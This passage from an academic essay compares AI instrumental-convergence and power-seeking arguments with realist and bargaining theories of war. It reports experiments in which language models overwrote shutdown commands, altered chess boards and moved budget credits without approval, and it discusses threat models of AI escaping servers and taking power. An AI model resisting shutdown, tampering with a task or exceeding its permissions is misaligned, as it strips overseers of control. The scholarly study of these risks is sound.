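Suppose $u$ is 100 and $v$ is 130. If the region matters to the agent by at most 20, the agent will take resources from it. If it matters by as much as 40, the theorem no longer guarantees this, and the agent may leave the region alone.

They illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits, in which the agent gains energy by burning a bit and spends energy to flip a 0 to a 1. From almost any starting point, an agent that wants 1s everywhere except in one region burns all but about one of that region's bits. An agent that wants 1s there too flips some of the region's bits and burns others, so inhabitants who liked their region as it was would lose out in both cases. The agent can still trade, but it does so only while trade brings it more than force would.

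Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent is more or less omniscient and stands outside its own universe, so they can represent its death only awkwardly. They also note that it can share the universe with other agents only if it already has some way to predict those agents' actions. They therefore set aside the same strategic problem that Bostrom did.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a different kind of result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), which Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out in detail before criticising it. Their agent moves from state to state and collects a reward in each, with later rewards counting for less. They define the power of a state as how well an agent starting there could do on average, across all the goals it might have:

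$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here the reward function $R$ assigns a reward to every state, and $\mathbb{E}_R$ is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward the agent can collect from state $s$ onwards. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

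In the example, let the agent stay for ever in whichever outcome it reaches, and draw the reward for each outcome at random, evenly between 0 and 1. An agent that has settled and is about to enter A then has a power of 0.5, the average of one random number. An agent that has waited has a power of 0.75, the average of the largest of three. (This 0.75 is an average reward and not a share of goals.)

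The theorem doesn't need evenly spread rewards. Any four different rewards can be shuffled among the four outcomes in 24 ways, of which 18 put the highest reward on B, C or D and six put it on A. Turner and colleagues prove the general version. If the futures open to an agent in one state include a relabelled copy of those open to it in a second, then at least as many shuffles give the first state more power as give the second more power. Under further conditions, at least as many shuffles also make moving to the first state the best choice as make moving to the second the best choice. Their model treats being switched off as a state that leads only to itself, so most shuffles favour avoiding it. They conjecture, but don't prove, that such agents would also gather resources at the expense of others.

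Each theorem relies on a different assumption. Benson-Tilsen and Soares have to specify how much the agent cares about each region. Turner and colleagues leave the goal open but give it the same weight as each of its shuffled versions, so a goal that favours settling counts no more than any other.

### How strong the bias is

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also studies an agent with randomly selected desires, and he finds fewer biases than Bostrom's list would suggest. He reports that the agent is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its desires, and towards choices that leave it more choices later, the last of which is the bias in the example. He finds no bias towards the other items on the list, including acquiring resources. In a passage quoted in *The Veto Variable* (2026), he concludes that "we should not give better than even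 odds" to the agent making choices that promote its survival.

The example exaggerates the bias because waiting keeps three times as many outcomes open as settling. If one action led to 1,000 possible outcomes and another to 1,100, the second would be best for only 52 per cent of random goals. Scrapping a robot leaves far more than one outcome open, because the world can carry on in countless ways without it. An agent with random desires about the whole world may well prefer one of these to any outcome it could reach by surviving.

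Thorstad uses this weakness against Turner and colleagues. He replaces the single switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. By the same theorem, most shuffles now favour entering Dreamland. In the smaller example, splitting A into nine slightly different ways of being switched off gives nine outcomes against three, so settling becomes best for three quarters of random goals. One can reply that a sensible agent would see that the nine are nearly the same and value them alike. Thorstad accepts this, but points out that the reply abandons the counting on which the theorem rests.

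That answer also weakens Gallow's result, because real goals treat similar outcomes alike. An agent that likes a world with a million paperclips will probably like one with a million and one, and steel helps it reach any such world. Randomly assigned desires have no such pattern, so a study of them probably understates how useful resources are to agents with recognisable goals. But once we rely on what real goals are like, we are no longer arguing from ignorance, and the goals people train into machines might include a dislike of taking over.

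Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines how much of the case for instrumental convergence holds under weak assumptions. His agent maximises expected utility, and he assumes about its goal only that it isn't indifferent to everything, that no goal is impossible, and that nobody has grounds to expect it to favour one outcome over another. He measures power by the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another does, plus others, an agent with a random goal is more likely than not to choose it. If it expands the range in every direction, as extra money or energy might, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

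Tarsney's argument supports survival as an instrumental goal more strongly than Gallow's does. A living agent can do nothing, as a dead one must, or it can act, so staying alive gives it at least as many lotteries to choose from. Tarsney admits that this is a slight idealisation, because it assumes that the world would turn out the same whether the agent died or lived and did nothing.

He then proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent will prefer. His proof uses the four outcomes from the example. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to a half, leaving the other three with a sixth each. An agent that is easy to please, with three good outcomes and one bad one, should rule out the bad one, because it then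 gets a good outcome for certain, compared with a five in six chance if it makes one of the good outcomes more likely. An agent that is hard to please, with one good outcome and three bad ones, should raise the probability of the good one, since a half is better than a third. Which position a random agent prefers therefore depends on whether agents tend to be easy or hard to please, and we can't determine that without knowing something about their goals.

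The difficulty disappears for an agent that could pick freely among A, B, C and D, because it would do at least as well as one that had settled or waited, whatever its goal. Tarsney shows that this carries over to near-absolute power, which almost any agent would find almost as attractive, unless its prospects were already good or the attempt would sacrifice too much. He expects convergence to be of relatively little help in predicting what AI agents will do in a world with many powerful actors, where none can hope for near-absolute power. Bostrom reached a similar limit informally when he confined his strongest claim to a singleton.

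### From what would help to what an agent will do

An agent may not seek power even when power would help it. Thorstad separates two claims that Bostrom's thesis joins with the word "implying". Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents will probably pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. He argues that the case for AI as an existential threat through power-seeking requires a still stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which is that many agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that nation-states may seek power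 without obliterating every competitor, because they may place at least modest value on the welfare of people elsewhere.

This objection is largely consistent with the theorems. The value that Thorstad puts on other people is the $\Delta$ in the inequality of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, and their theorem doesn't apply when $\Delta$ is large enough. They would agree that an agent that cares enough about us won't dismantle our region for its resources. The disagreement is over how likely real AI systems are to care that much.

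Thorstad is fairly optimistic. He grants that training can go wrong, as when an agent rewarded for leaving no visibly dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. But he thinks such cases involve very simple systems, and that a model trained on most of human knowledge will understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he calls far from the best, what it would do as a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused, for good moral reasons. But a refusal in conversation is weak evidence of what a system would do with real tools and a job to finish, and a system may understand morality without being motivated by it. Thorstad had conceded this distinction in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), where he asked for an argument that superintelligent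 agents would lack the motivation.

Thorstad's more telling point concerns the shuffled goals. He could help an old lady cross the road, or he could rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of shuffling his values among those four acts favour a crime, but it doesn't follow that he is lucky not to be a criminal, because his upbringing was nothing like a shuffle. Training isn't a shuffle either, but the concern about AI doesn't require it to be. Tarsney sets out the extra premise it does need, that developers would find it hard to be confident, before they first deploy a system, that training had removed the default tendency to seek power. He says a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

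### Tests on language models

A clean test of the thesis would give a system many unrelated final goals, keep its situation the same, and count how often it chose the same means. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), by Yufei He and colleagues, approaches this indirectly with InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 tasks that give a language model various goals, such as running a climate conference or keeping a small team productive. The tasks test whether the model reasons about evading shutdown, hacking computers, copying itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned or deceiving people. A separate language model judges whether each answer shows the behaviour being tested.

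Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave these tasks to OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model with published copies from successive stages of its training. After training on example answers, the model showed instrumental behaviour on 19 of the 76 tasks. After further training on comparisons between better and worse answers, it did so on 29. The developers then rewarded it for correct solutions to problems that a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and coding. The count rose to 35 early in this stage, then fell to 9 in the final version. For a larger model in the same family, the comparison covered only two copies, and the count fell from 27 after training on example answers to 17 in the final version.

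If stronger optimisers always sought more power, the count should have kept rising. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a reward for getting a sum right gives a model little reason to gather resources or avoid shutdown. This fits Bostrom's argument, in which the reason to survive depends on a goal that extends into the future. They also allow that the final model may have the same underlying tendency but be less likely to voice such reasoning. The benchmark also has weaknesses. Its climate-conference task includes a question about steps that "humans may not immediately notice", which comes close to requesting deception. A second AI judge agreed with the main judge on 88 per cent of the final model's answers but only 55 per cent of those at the peak, so the height of the peak is uncertain and the low final figure is more reliable.

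Other experiments look at what models do with tools. *Lessons from a Chimp*, a 2025 critique of research on AI scheming, describes agents that played chess against Stockfish, a very strong chess program, and occasionally altered the board in their own favour, especially when the experimenters had told them they couldn't win by normal play. In another experiment, models working through mathematics problems sometimes overwrote a command that would shut them down, even when explicitly told not to. A later analysis by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda traced much of the shutdown resistance to ambiguous instructions.

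Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, designed their tests to rule out such explanations. They gave ten models seven realistic office tasks, such as keeping a cloud service running through a budget shortfall. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut. In the budget task, the shortcut was to take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. The researchers changed one condition at a time. Over 1,680 runs, the models took the shortcut 86 times, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models took it 57 times, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did.

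Models took the shortcut more often when it was more useful. With the official route open and the shortcut forbidden, they took it in 4 of 210 runs. When the researchers blocked the official route, that rose to 37. When the researchers permitted the shortcut, models took it in about 8 per cent of runs if it helped with the task, and in about half of one per cent if it didn't. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. This is decent evidence that the models sometimes choose a means because it serves their task, which is the core reasoning of the convergence argument. In 74 of the 83 cases confirmed in the run logs, the model had tried the official route before turning to the shortcut.

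These results are much weaker evidence that different goals lead to the same means. Three of the seven tasks produced 73 of the 86 cases, so the behaviour was not spread evenly across goals. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also found no direct sign of strategic planning against users. The tasks were short, and none offered anything like the near-absolute power at which Tarsney expects convergence to predict best, so a low rate here is little evidence about that case.

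The results also bear on Omohundro's idea of a drive as something present unless counteracted. When the official route in the budget task was blocked, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished, while GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits and noted that finance would sort it out later. In a follow-up on the two Gemini models and the three tasks with the most shortcuts, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs with the official route blocked. A reminder of the policy reduced this to 4, as did an approved way to report that they were stuck. Most of the remaining shortcuts were budget transfers, where the tool for moving the money was readily available.

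## Do the two arguments share one logic?

In the office tests, language models took the shortcut more often once the researchers had closed the official route, although the task was unchanged. The shortcut was useful because of the task, and the situation left the models few other ways to finish. Realists build their theory around the situation, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom start from the agent's goal.

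Realists have sometimes disagreed about whether states want power for its own sake. In *Realism, Neorealism and the Study of World Politics*, the political scientist Robert Keohane traces three assumptions back to the Greek historian Thucydides. They are that states are the main actors, that they seek power either as an end or as a means, and that they behave more or less rationally. Waltz argued firmly that power is a means, and Bostrom did the same in his own field, which makes their arguments comparable.

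| | Waltz | Mearsheimer | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims | Survival, and beyond that anything | Survival first; other aims vary | Almost any final goal that extends into the future |
| Rationality | Weak: careless states pay for their mistakes | Strong: states calculate well | Strong: the more intelligent the agent, the safer the prediction |
| Rivals | At least two units | Several great powers able to hurt one another | None needed |
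| Enforcement | None | None | No premise about it |
| Uncertainty | States don't know what others will do | States don't know others' intentions, now or later | The forecaster doesn't know the agent's goal |
| What follows | Balances of power form, and prudent states seek enough power to keep their place | Great powers expand towards regional hegemony when they can | Agents protect themselves and their goals, and a singleton gathers resources without limit |

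States and Bostrom's singleton both lack what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations* calls "a common rule-making and enforcing authority", but the singleton lacks one only because nothing else is strong enough to fill the role.

The two arguments differ in who is uncertain. Mearsheimer's states arm because they are unsure about each other. In Bostrom's argument, the person making the forecast doesn't know what the agent wants. The agent will still gather resources even if it knows nearly everything about its surroundings, as the agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares does.

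### The common form

With those differences set aside, both arguments run like this:

1. The actors' final ends are unknown, or too varied to list.
2. In the actors' circumstances, one means would serve nearly all of those ends.
3. Actors tend to adopt means that serve their ends.
4. So most of them will probably adopt this means, whatever their ends are.

For Waltz, power is an indirect means to a state's goals. It helps the state survive, and in his reply to Keohane he writes that only a state sure of its survival can safely seek "tranquility, profit, and power". For Bostrom, the means include continued existence, a stable goal and resources.

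In the same reply, Waltz says realists predict a state's behaviour by asking, "How would we expect any state so placed to act?" His example is China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, which surprised General MacArthur. Waltz thinks that when a great power's forces approached the Yalu, the river on China's border, almost any Chinese government would have sent troops if it could. A forecaster could have reached that conclusion without studying Mao's beliefs. Bostrom likewise thinks one could predict some of a superintelligence's behaviour while knowing virtually nothing about its final goals.

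Both predictions are coarse. Waltz says that we can learn "a small number of big and important things" from structures. Bostrom warns that a superintelligence might pursue the expected means in ways nobody has thought of, perhaps using undiscovered physics. Someone who accepts his thesis can expect the agent to want energy but can't predict the source.

The conclusion depends most on the third step, because a means can be useful to an actor that never adopts it. Thorstad makes this point against Bostrom, but it also applies to realists. The three theorists justify the step differently. Mearsheimer assumes that states reason well. Waltz relies on competition: a state can behave as it pleases but will fare badly if some of the others make reasonably intelligent decisions. When Keohane objected that states rarely die, Waltz continued to defend selection but granted that it works less well among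 a few large firms than among many small ones. He also allowed that most states are sensitive to costs, and that for convenience one could call this an assumption of rationality.

Bostrom relies on intelligence, since a cleverer agent is more likely to notice what would help it. His prediction therefore becomes more reliable as the agent grows more capable, while the realist prediction becomes more reliable as competition grows harsher. Waltz's reasoning would be the better guide to many mediocre AI systems competing for customers, but it would not help with a single highly capable system that has no competitors.

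### Where the pressure comes from

In realism, the pressure comes from the situation. For years after 1945, the historian A. J. P. Taylor expected Germany to make another bid for supremacy in Europe. When it didn't, he concluded that the Germans had changed their national character. Waltz replies that the main change was in Germany's position, since it was no longer a great power and two much stronger states dominated the world. On his account, a new position is enough to change what a state does.

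A new position would also change what Bostrom's agent does, but its reason for acquiring resources would last as long as its goal. A paperclip maker that can't get more steel this year still has a use for steel and will take the next opportunity to get it.

The contrast is weaker in the formal work, where the agent's situation matters too. Some results in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), for example, relate an agent's power to the structure of its environment, meaning which positions lead to which others. If every road runs through one mountain pass, the pass is useful to a traveller with any destination, even if there are no other travellers. In Atari games, avoiding death helps both an agent trying to finish the game and one rewarded for curiosity. Both arguments therefore depend on circumstances, but the important circumstance in realism is the presence of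 other units, while in the AI argument it may be only the layout of the environment.

Another difference is that Waltz assumes states want to survive, whereas Bostrom derives an interest in survival from other goals. Waltz comes close to the same derivation when he says that states can safely pursue other aims only once their survival is assured, and Mearsheimer comes closer still. Neither realist needs this derivation, though, because a state that wanted survival for its own sake would behave the same way.

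The derivation matters for an AI system because a derived interest lasts only while it is useful. In an example from Hendrycks's textbook, an AI system guards a sensitive database on the same server it runs on, and it detects an intruder. Shutting down the server would stop the intrusion but also switch off the system. If the system expects its operators to understand and restart it, shutting down may be its best choice. A state in Mearsheimer's theory would never make that choice, because it puts survival above every other goal.

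Finally, realists measure power relative to rivals. Mearsheimer explains why Waltz thinks it foolish for a threatened state to bandwagon, or join the state that threatens it. Suppose a weak state has a strength of 8 and its dangerous neighbour 10. Together they conquer a third state, and the neighbour takes 5 units of the gain and gives the weak state 1. The weak state grows from 8 to 9, but the gap between them widens from 2 to 6, so it is in more danger than before.

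An agent that wanted steel for paperclips and had nothing to fear from its partner would be happy with the deal. It would also want ore from an asteroid that interested no rival. It would gain nothing from a storm that sank a rival's fleet, whereas states in an anarchic system would welcome one. Relative power can still matter to Bostrom's agent, which would have reason to eliminate threats to itself if it could. He adds that humans might be threats, which is a realist's reason for attacking them, and that they "certainly constitute physical resources", which is not.

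### Rivals and enforcers

These differences become easier to see if one varies two conditions separately: whether the agent has rivals, and whether there is an enforcer, meaning an authority able and willing to stop units from harming one another. An agent has reason to acquire some extra power if

$$G + pL > c$$

Here $G$ is what the extra power adds directly to the agent's final goal, such as more paperclips from extra steel. $L$ is what the agent would lose, by its own standards, if someone destroyed it, and $p$ is how much the extra power lowers the chance of that. The term $c$ is what the agent gives up to get the power, including any losses from how others respond. The realist argument concerns $pL$, while Bostrom's also covers $G$. In what follows, $G$ is 2 and $L$ is 100.

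When an agent has rivals and no enforcer, as China did in 1950, both arguments predict that it will seek power. If more power cuts the chance of destruction by 5 percentage points, $pL$ is 5, and the agent should give up as much as 7 to get that power. A state with no direct use for the power should still give up as much as 5.

But rivals can also restrain one another. Thompson (2025) models superintelligent systems that want to take what humans have, with no higher authority to stop them. If people can flee from one system to another, the systems compete for them, and none takes everything. Even a single system that people cannot escape benefits from what they produce, so it has a reason to leave them enough to keep producing. Both results depend on humans making something that the system couldn't get more easily without them. That assumption is reasonable for a medieval king and his peasants,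 but a single system with mature technology might gain more by using the land for something else.

**Rivals under an enforcer.** Waltz quotes the political scientist Roy Macridis, who wrote that speculating about a Franco-German war in the 1950s or 1960s was as boring as contemplating a war between Sparta and Athens under the Roman Empire. Sparta and Athens were still neighbours, but Rome would not have let them fight. If an enforcer reduces the danger so much that extra power lowers the chance of destruction by only a tenth of a percentage point, $pL$ falls to 0.1. A state with no other use for power then has almost no reason to arm.

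The paperclip maker's sum is 2.1, so it should still acquire resources that cost less than that. The enforcer has made theft expensive, so the paperclip maker will probably buy them. Firms in a country with working courts behave similarly, competing hard for money without raising armies. The enforcer has removed the realist's reason for seeking power, but it has only changed the methods of an agent that wants resources to pursue its goal.

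**No rivals and no enforcer.** An agent alone on an empty planet has nobody to balance against or fear, so $p$ is zero and realists have nothing to predict. For Mearsheimer, a great power that dominated the whole globe would have as much power as its security requires. But the planet's ore is unguarded, so it may cost the agent only 1, and $G$ is still 2. Bostrom therefore predicts that the agent will mine the planet and go on to the next one.

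A realist might reply that the agent can't be sure it is alone. Bostrom expects a lone superintelligence to spend some resources on defences. He also says that a world government unsure of its own stability might avoid technologies that would help rebels. The agent can therefore fear possible rivals even on the empty planet, but it would expand without that fear.

Realists turn to other explanations when threats recede. Mearsheimer reports the view of Barry Posen, a political scientist influenced by Waltz, that states follow realist logic when others seriously threaten them, but that when they are safer, the failings of their military organisations lead them into bad policies. Predicting a safe state's behaviour therefore requires examining its internal workings. Bostrom's argument starts from the agent's own goals, so it still applies when the agent is safe. Realism is most useful in a world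 of many powerful actors, where Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be least useful.

**No rivals, but an enforcer.** An example is a single AI system whose operators can switch it off. Realists would have no reason to expect conflict, since the operators have authority over the system. On Bostrom's argument, the agent will keep to the resources its operators allow, because taking forbidden ones might set back its goals far more. But he warns against relying on this. An agent that calculates digits of pi may cooperate while cooperation yields more digits, but if it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn".

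A state that fears other states would welcome a reliable enforcer, but the AI agent might see one as an obstacle, as the chess robot sees the roboticist who comes to unplug it. If the agent became strong enough to resist its operators, they could no longer act as its enforcer and would become its rivals.

### Hendrycks's comparison

The fullest published comparison of the two arguments is probably the one in Hendrycks's textbook. He first presents instrumental convergence as a reason for agents to seek power that comes from rational agency itself. He then summarises structural realism in a note, and asks whether AI systems could come to be in the position of states. He names two main conditions and three minor ones:

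1. The AI system aims to preserve itself.
2. It has no higher authority to protect it.
3. Others can harm it, for instance by hacking it.
4. It is rational and has long-term goals.
5. It is uncertain about other agents' intentions.

Hendrycks takes the first condition from instrumental convergence and also supports it with an evolutionary argument that systems which preserve themselves and spread their goals will become more common over time. This argument resembles Waltz's use of selection and would hold even for systems that never reason about their own survival.

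Hendrycks describes four situations in which an AI system might lack a protector. Autonomous systems outside the control of any company or government might not have rights and would have to protect themselves. Systems involved in crime could not safely go to the authorities, so they might gather power as crime syndicates do. Instability could also remove a system's protector, for example if a competitor destroyed the company that runs it, or if a world war or an extremely lethal pandemic left civilisation in turmoil. The system might then use cyberattacks to break out of its servers and spread across the internet, which would put it in the first situation. Finally, AI systems might advise political leaders or help to run armies, and he expects them to seek power for the same reasons that states do.

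The first two situations fit the realist premise well. The third depends on how complete the breakdown is, because a bankrupt company's machines usually pass to its creditors and stay under the law. In the last, the actor without a protector is the state that the AI system serves. An AI adviser that wanted only to carry out its instructions would recommend more tanks for the same reasons a human general would, even if it did not care whether anyone switched it off afterwards. Realism explains that case without instrumental convergence.

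Hendrycks grants that the five conditions may not always hold, and he uses them to look for remedies. AI systems would have less to fear if they could verify each other's intentions, and less need to arm if research on controlling them let them make credible promises not to attack. Better shared defences, against cyberattacks for example, would make dominance harder to achieve. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes on Waltz say that critics can either deny that his conclusions follow from his premises, or accept that they follow but deny that the premises are permanent. Hendrycks takes the second approach, which seems more promising for AI because people are still deciding what conditions these systems will operate in.

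### Two links of one chain

Hendrycks's use of instrumental convergence suggests that the two arguments are consecutive steps in one argument. Instrumental convergence explains why an agent with almost any long-term goal would want to survive. Realism then explains why agents that want to survive compete for power when nobody protects them. In the inequality, the agent's goal determines $L$, what it stands to lose, and the situation strongly affects $p$. Their product is large only if neither is close to zero.

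This reading fits Waltz's own description of neorealism as adding the effects of structure to earlier realists' unit-level explanations, which makes structure one part of a joint explanation.

The reading also explains how an agent with modest goals could come to seek a good deal of power. Suppose an AI system's only goal is to translate letters for the next fifty years. It has little use for extra resources, so $G$ is close to zero, and it would gather few if it were alone. But under anarchy, rivals could delete it and nobody would stop them. Deletion would end its translating, so anarchy gives it a reason to build defences that it would not have from its goal alone.

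But the two arguments don't match exactly. Realists, as Hendrycks summarises them, hold that survival takes precedence over all other goals, whereas convergence establishes only that survival is useful. An agent whose work is nearly finished might lose only 2 units of value if it were destroyed. It should give up 1 unit for certain protection only if the chance of attack is above 50 per cent. For a state with 100 units to lose, the threshold is 1 per cent. Hendrycks partly fixes this by requiring that the agent have long-term goals, but such an agent might still sacrifice itself for those goals, as the system guarding the database might.

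Goals can also lead an agent to seek power for reasons unrelated to anarchy. The agent on the empty planet expands because the ore is useful, which is the $G$ in the inequality, and it would do so without any fear of being destroyed. Realism isn't needed to explain that expansion, and realists don't need instrumental convergence to explain states, since they can assume that states want to survive or derive that wish from selection. The chain therefore describes one way AI systems might come to seek power, through fear of one another, but leaves out the way that worries Bostrom most.

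The best-known argument that AI is an existential threat mostly uses the direct route. Thorstad sets out a version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which has six steps. The first two are that building powerful AI agents will become possible and affordable by 2070, and that there will be strong incentives to build them. The third is that aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. The last three are that some misaligned agents will seek power over humans, that this will grow until humanity has lost all its power, and that the loss will be an existential catastrophe. Instrumental convergence supports the steps about the difficulty of alignment and the pursuit of power. None of the steps requires AI systems to fear each other. Realism could bear on the incentives, since governments that fear each other have a reason to build powerful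 systems before their rivals do, but that fear is between states, not AI systems.

Remedies can also affect the two routes differently. A reliable protector would mainly reduce conflict that arises from fear. Confining AI systems to short tasks would weaken both motives, because a system that is nearly done has little to lose by being switched off and little time to use any resources it gathered.

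## From seeking power to open conflict

An agent can have strong reasons to seek power and never fight anyone for it. Oil companies that want the same fields bid for them, and most rival states are at peace in most years. Fighting uses up resources and usually destroys part of what the two sides want, so both would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division a war would produce. An account of how power-seeking leads to conflict has to explain why they fail to reach such an agreement.

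### Arming out of fear

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma, in which one side's precautions alarm another, in 1950. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, asked what makes it better or worse, and he began with Rousseau's stag hunt. Translated into arms, each state likes it best when nobody arms, because arms cost money. Being the only one with arms comes next, then an arms race, and being unarmed beside an armed neighbour is worst. Scoring these outcomes from 4 down to 1, with A's score first, gives this table:

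| | B stays unarmed | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays unarmed** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A arms** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If A is sure that B will stay unarmed, it should do the same and get 4 instead of 3. If A is sure that B will arm, it should arm and get 2 instead of 1. When A is unsure, let $q$ be the chance that B stays unarmed. Staying unarmed is better for A if

$$4q + (1-q) > 3q + 2(1-q)$$

which is true when $q$ is above one half. Two states that both want disarmament more than anything else will therefore both arm if each thinks the other more likely than not to do so.

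Jervis argues that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. Suppose that being caught unarmed means conquest, so that A's payoff for it falls from 1 to minus 7. A must now be more than 90 per cent sure that B will stay unarmed before staying unarmed is the better choice. In the stag hunt, a hunter who will starve unless he eats tonight will chase the rabbit, even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. Jervis compares Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, protected by the sea, could wait until an aggressor had shown its aims, while Austria, surrounded by strong powers, felt it had to interfere in its neighbours' affairs early.

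Governments can also overlook the best outcome. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The officer who wrote it considers what would follow if Britain built a line, if Russia built one, and if both did, and concludes that Britain should build. He never mentions the possibility that neither country would build.

Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers are always in this predicament and that it almost invariably makes them compete for the means to security. But states can compete in this way, for example in an arms race, for decades without going to war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that anarchy explains why nothing stops a state from using force, but not why a state would choose something so costly when it could negotiate. He doubts that two states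 in a stag hunt would fail to reach the outcome they both like best, since they could talk. Talk has limits, though, because in the table a state that has secretly decided to arm still gains if its neighbour doesn't, so it would promise to stay unarmed whatever it intended to do.

### Why rational enemies should settle

Fearon's own model starts from the cost of war. Suppose A and B both want a province worth 1, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, A takes all of it with probability 0.6, and the war costs each side 0.1 whoever wins. A can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting, and B can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. So if A gets any share between 0.5 and 0.7, both sides do better than they would by going to war. In general, if $p$ is A's chance of winning, $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the costs of war and $x$ is A's share, both prefer peace when

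$$p - c_A < x < p + c_B$$

The width of the range is the sum of the two costs, here 0.2. It doesn't depend on goodwill, since each side would take the whole province if it could. For the debate about AI, this means that even a total conflict of goals isn't enough to predict a war.

Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational states might fail to reach such a deal. He finds a third reason, that some prizes can't be divided, such as the Spanish throne, less convincing because states can usually balance a deal with money or other concessions. He notes that such prizes can also be allocated by lottery, as Mafia families have done with construction contracts.

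One convincing reason is private information. Suppose B has weapons that A doesn't know about, and B puts its own chance of winning at 0.7 while A still puts its own at 0.6. A will hold out for at least 0.5 and B for at least 0.6, which adds up to more than there is to share. B could tell A about the weapons, but a weak state would make the same claim to get better terms, and proving it might help A defend against them. Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Japan's leaders were willing to compromise, but the Russians thought little of Japan's army and had no reason to believe Japanese claims about its quality. Japan could have explained how it planned to win, but that might have spoiled the plan.

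### How a power shift breaks the deal

The other reason is a commitment problem. A deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one side will later have reason to break it and nobody can enforce it. This can happen even when each side knows everything about the other.

Suppose the province yields a prize of 1 in each of four periods. A single war decides who gets all four prizes, and each side takes a one-time loss of 0.1. A's chance of winning is 0.6 now. From the second period on, that chance will be 0.9 and A will make the offers.

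If B fights now, it has a 0.4 chance of winning all four prizes, which is worth 1.6, or 1.5 after the cost of the war. If it keeps the peace, A can give it at most all of the first prize now, worth 1. B is weak after that, and fighting in the second period would be worth only 0.1 × 3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to it, so A has no reason to offer it more than 0.2 in total for the last three prizes. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.2 to B, so B attacks.

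The war is worth 2.3 to A and 1.5 to B, but both would do better under a treaty that gave A 0.6 of every prize and B the rest, which would be worth 2.4 and 1.6. A would sign such a treaty today. The treaty would give A 1.8 from the last three prizes, but once A is strong it could demand 2.8, and B can foresee this. Neither side hates the other or misjudges its strength. In Fearon's account, the declining state can have reason to fight even if it doesn't fear an invasion, because it would have to accept a worse peace later.

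Anarchy matters here, more specifically than in the usual argument, because no authority can hold A to the treaty. Such an authority would prevent the war without changing what either side wants or how strong it is. Without one, the outcome depends on how much A grows. In this example, if A's chance rose only to 0.7, B could still expect 0.8 from the later periods, and A could keep B from attacking by handing over at least 0.7 of the first prize. A peaceful bargain becomes impossible once A's later chance exceeds 0.8. A rising state may therefore gain by limiting its own strength, if others can rely on the limit. Fearon interprets the old European custom of compensation this way, under which a state that won territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too.

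Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, but he is more careful about 1914. German leaders feared Russia's growing army, and Russia couldn't credibly promise to hold back in the Balkans once it was stronger. But the Germans also seem to have hoped that Russia would back down, so their fear probably made them more willing to risk war and was not its only cause.

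Two variants of the commitment problem matter for AI. In one, the thing in dispute is a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. In the other, whoever strikes first has a large advantage. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. With no sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Repeated meetings don't solve this, because a man who wrongly trusts the other may not survive to the next one.

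### Goldstein on war between AI and humanity

In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, the philosopher Goldstein (2025) applies Fearon's model to AI systems that have roughly human abilities, can reason strategically and have goals that conflict with ours. He places his analysis in the realist tradition because it looks for the causes of war in the parties' relative power and incentives rather than in the motives of particular leaders. He expects the conflict of goals partly because of instrumental convergence. The two theories are therefore steps in one argument, as they are for Hendrycks, but Goldstein attributes war to failed bargaining and not directly to the wish for power. The AI systems would not need a government of their own to go to war, since most wars today are civil wars.

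Goldstein expects three causes of war to be unusually strong between people and AI systems.

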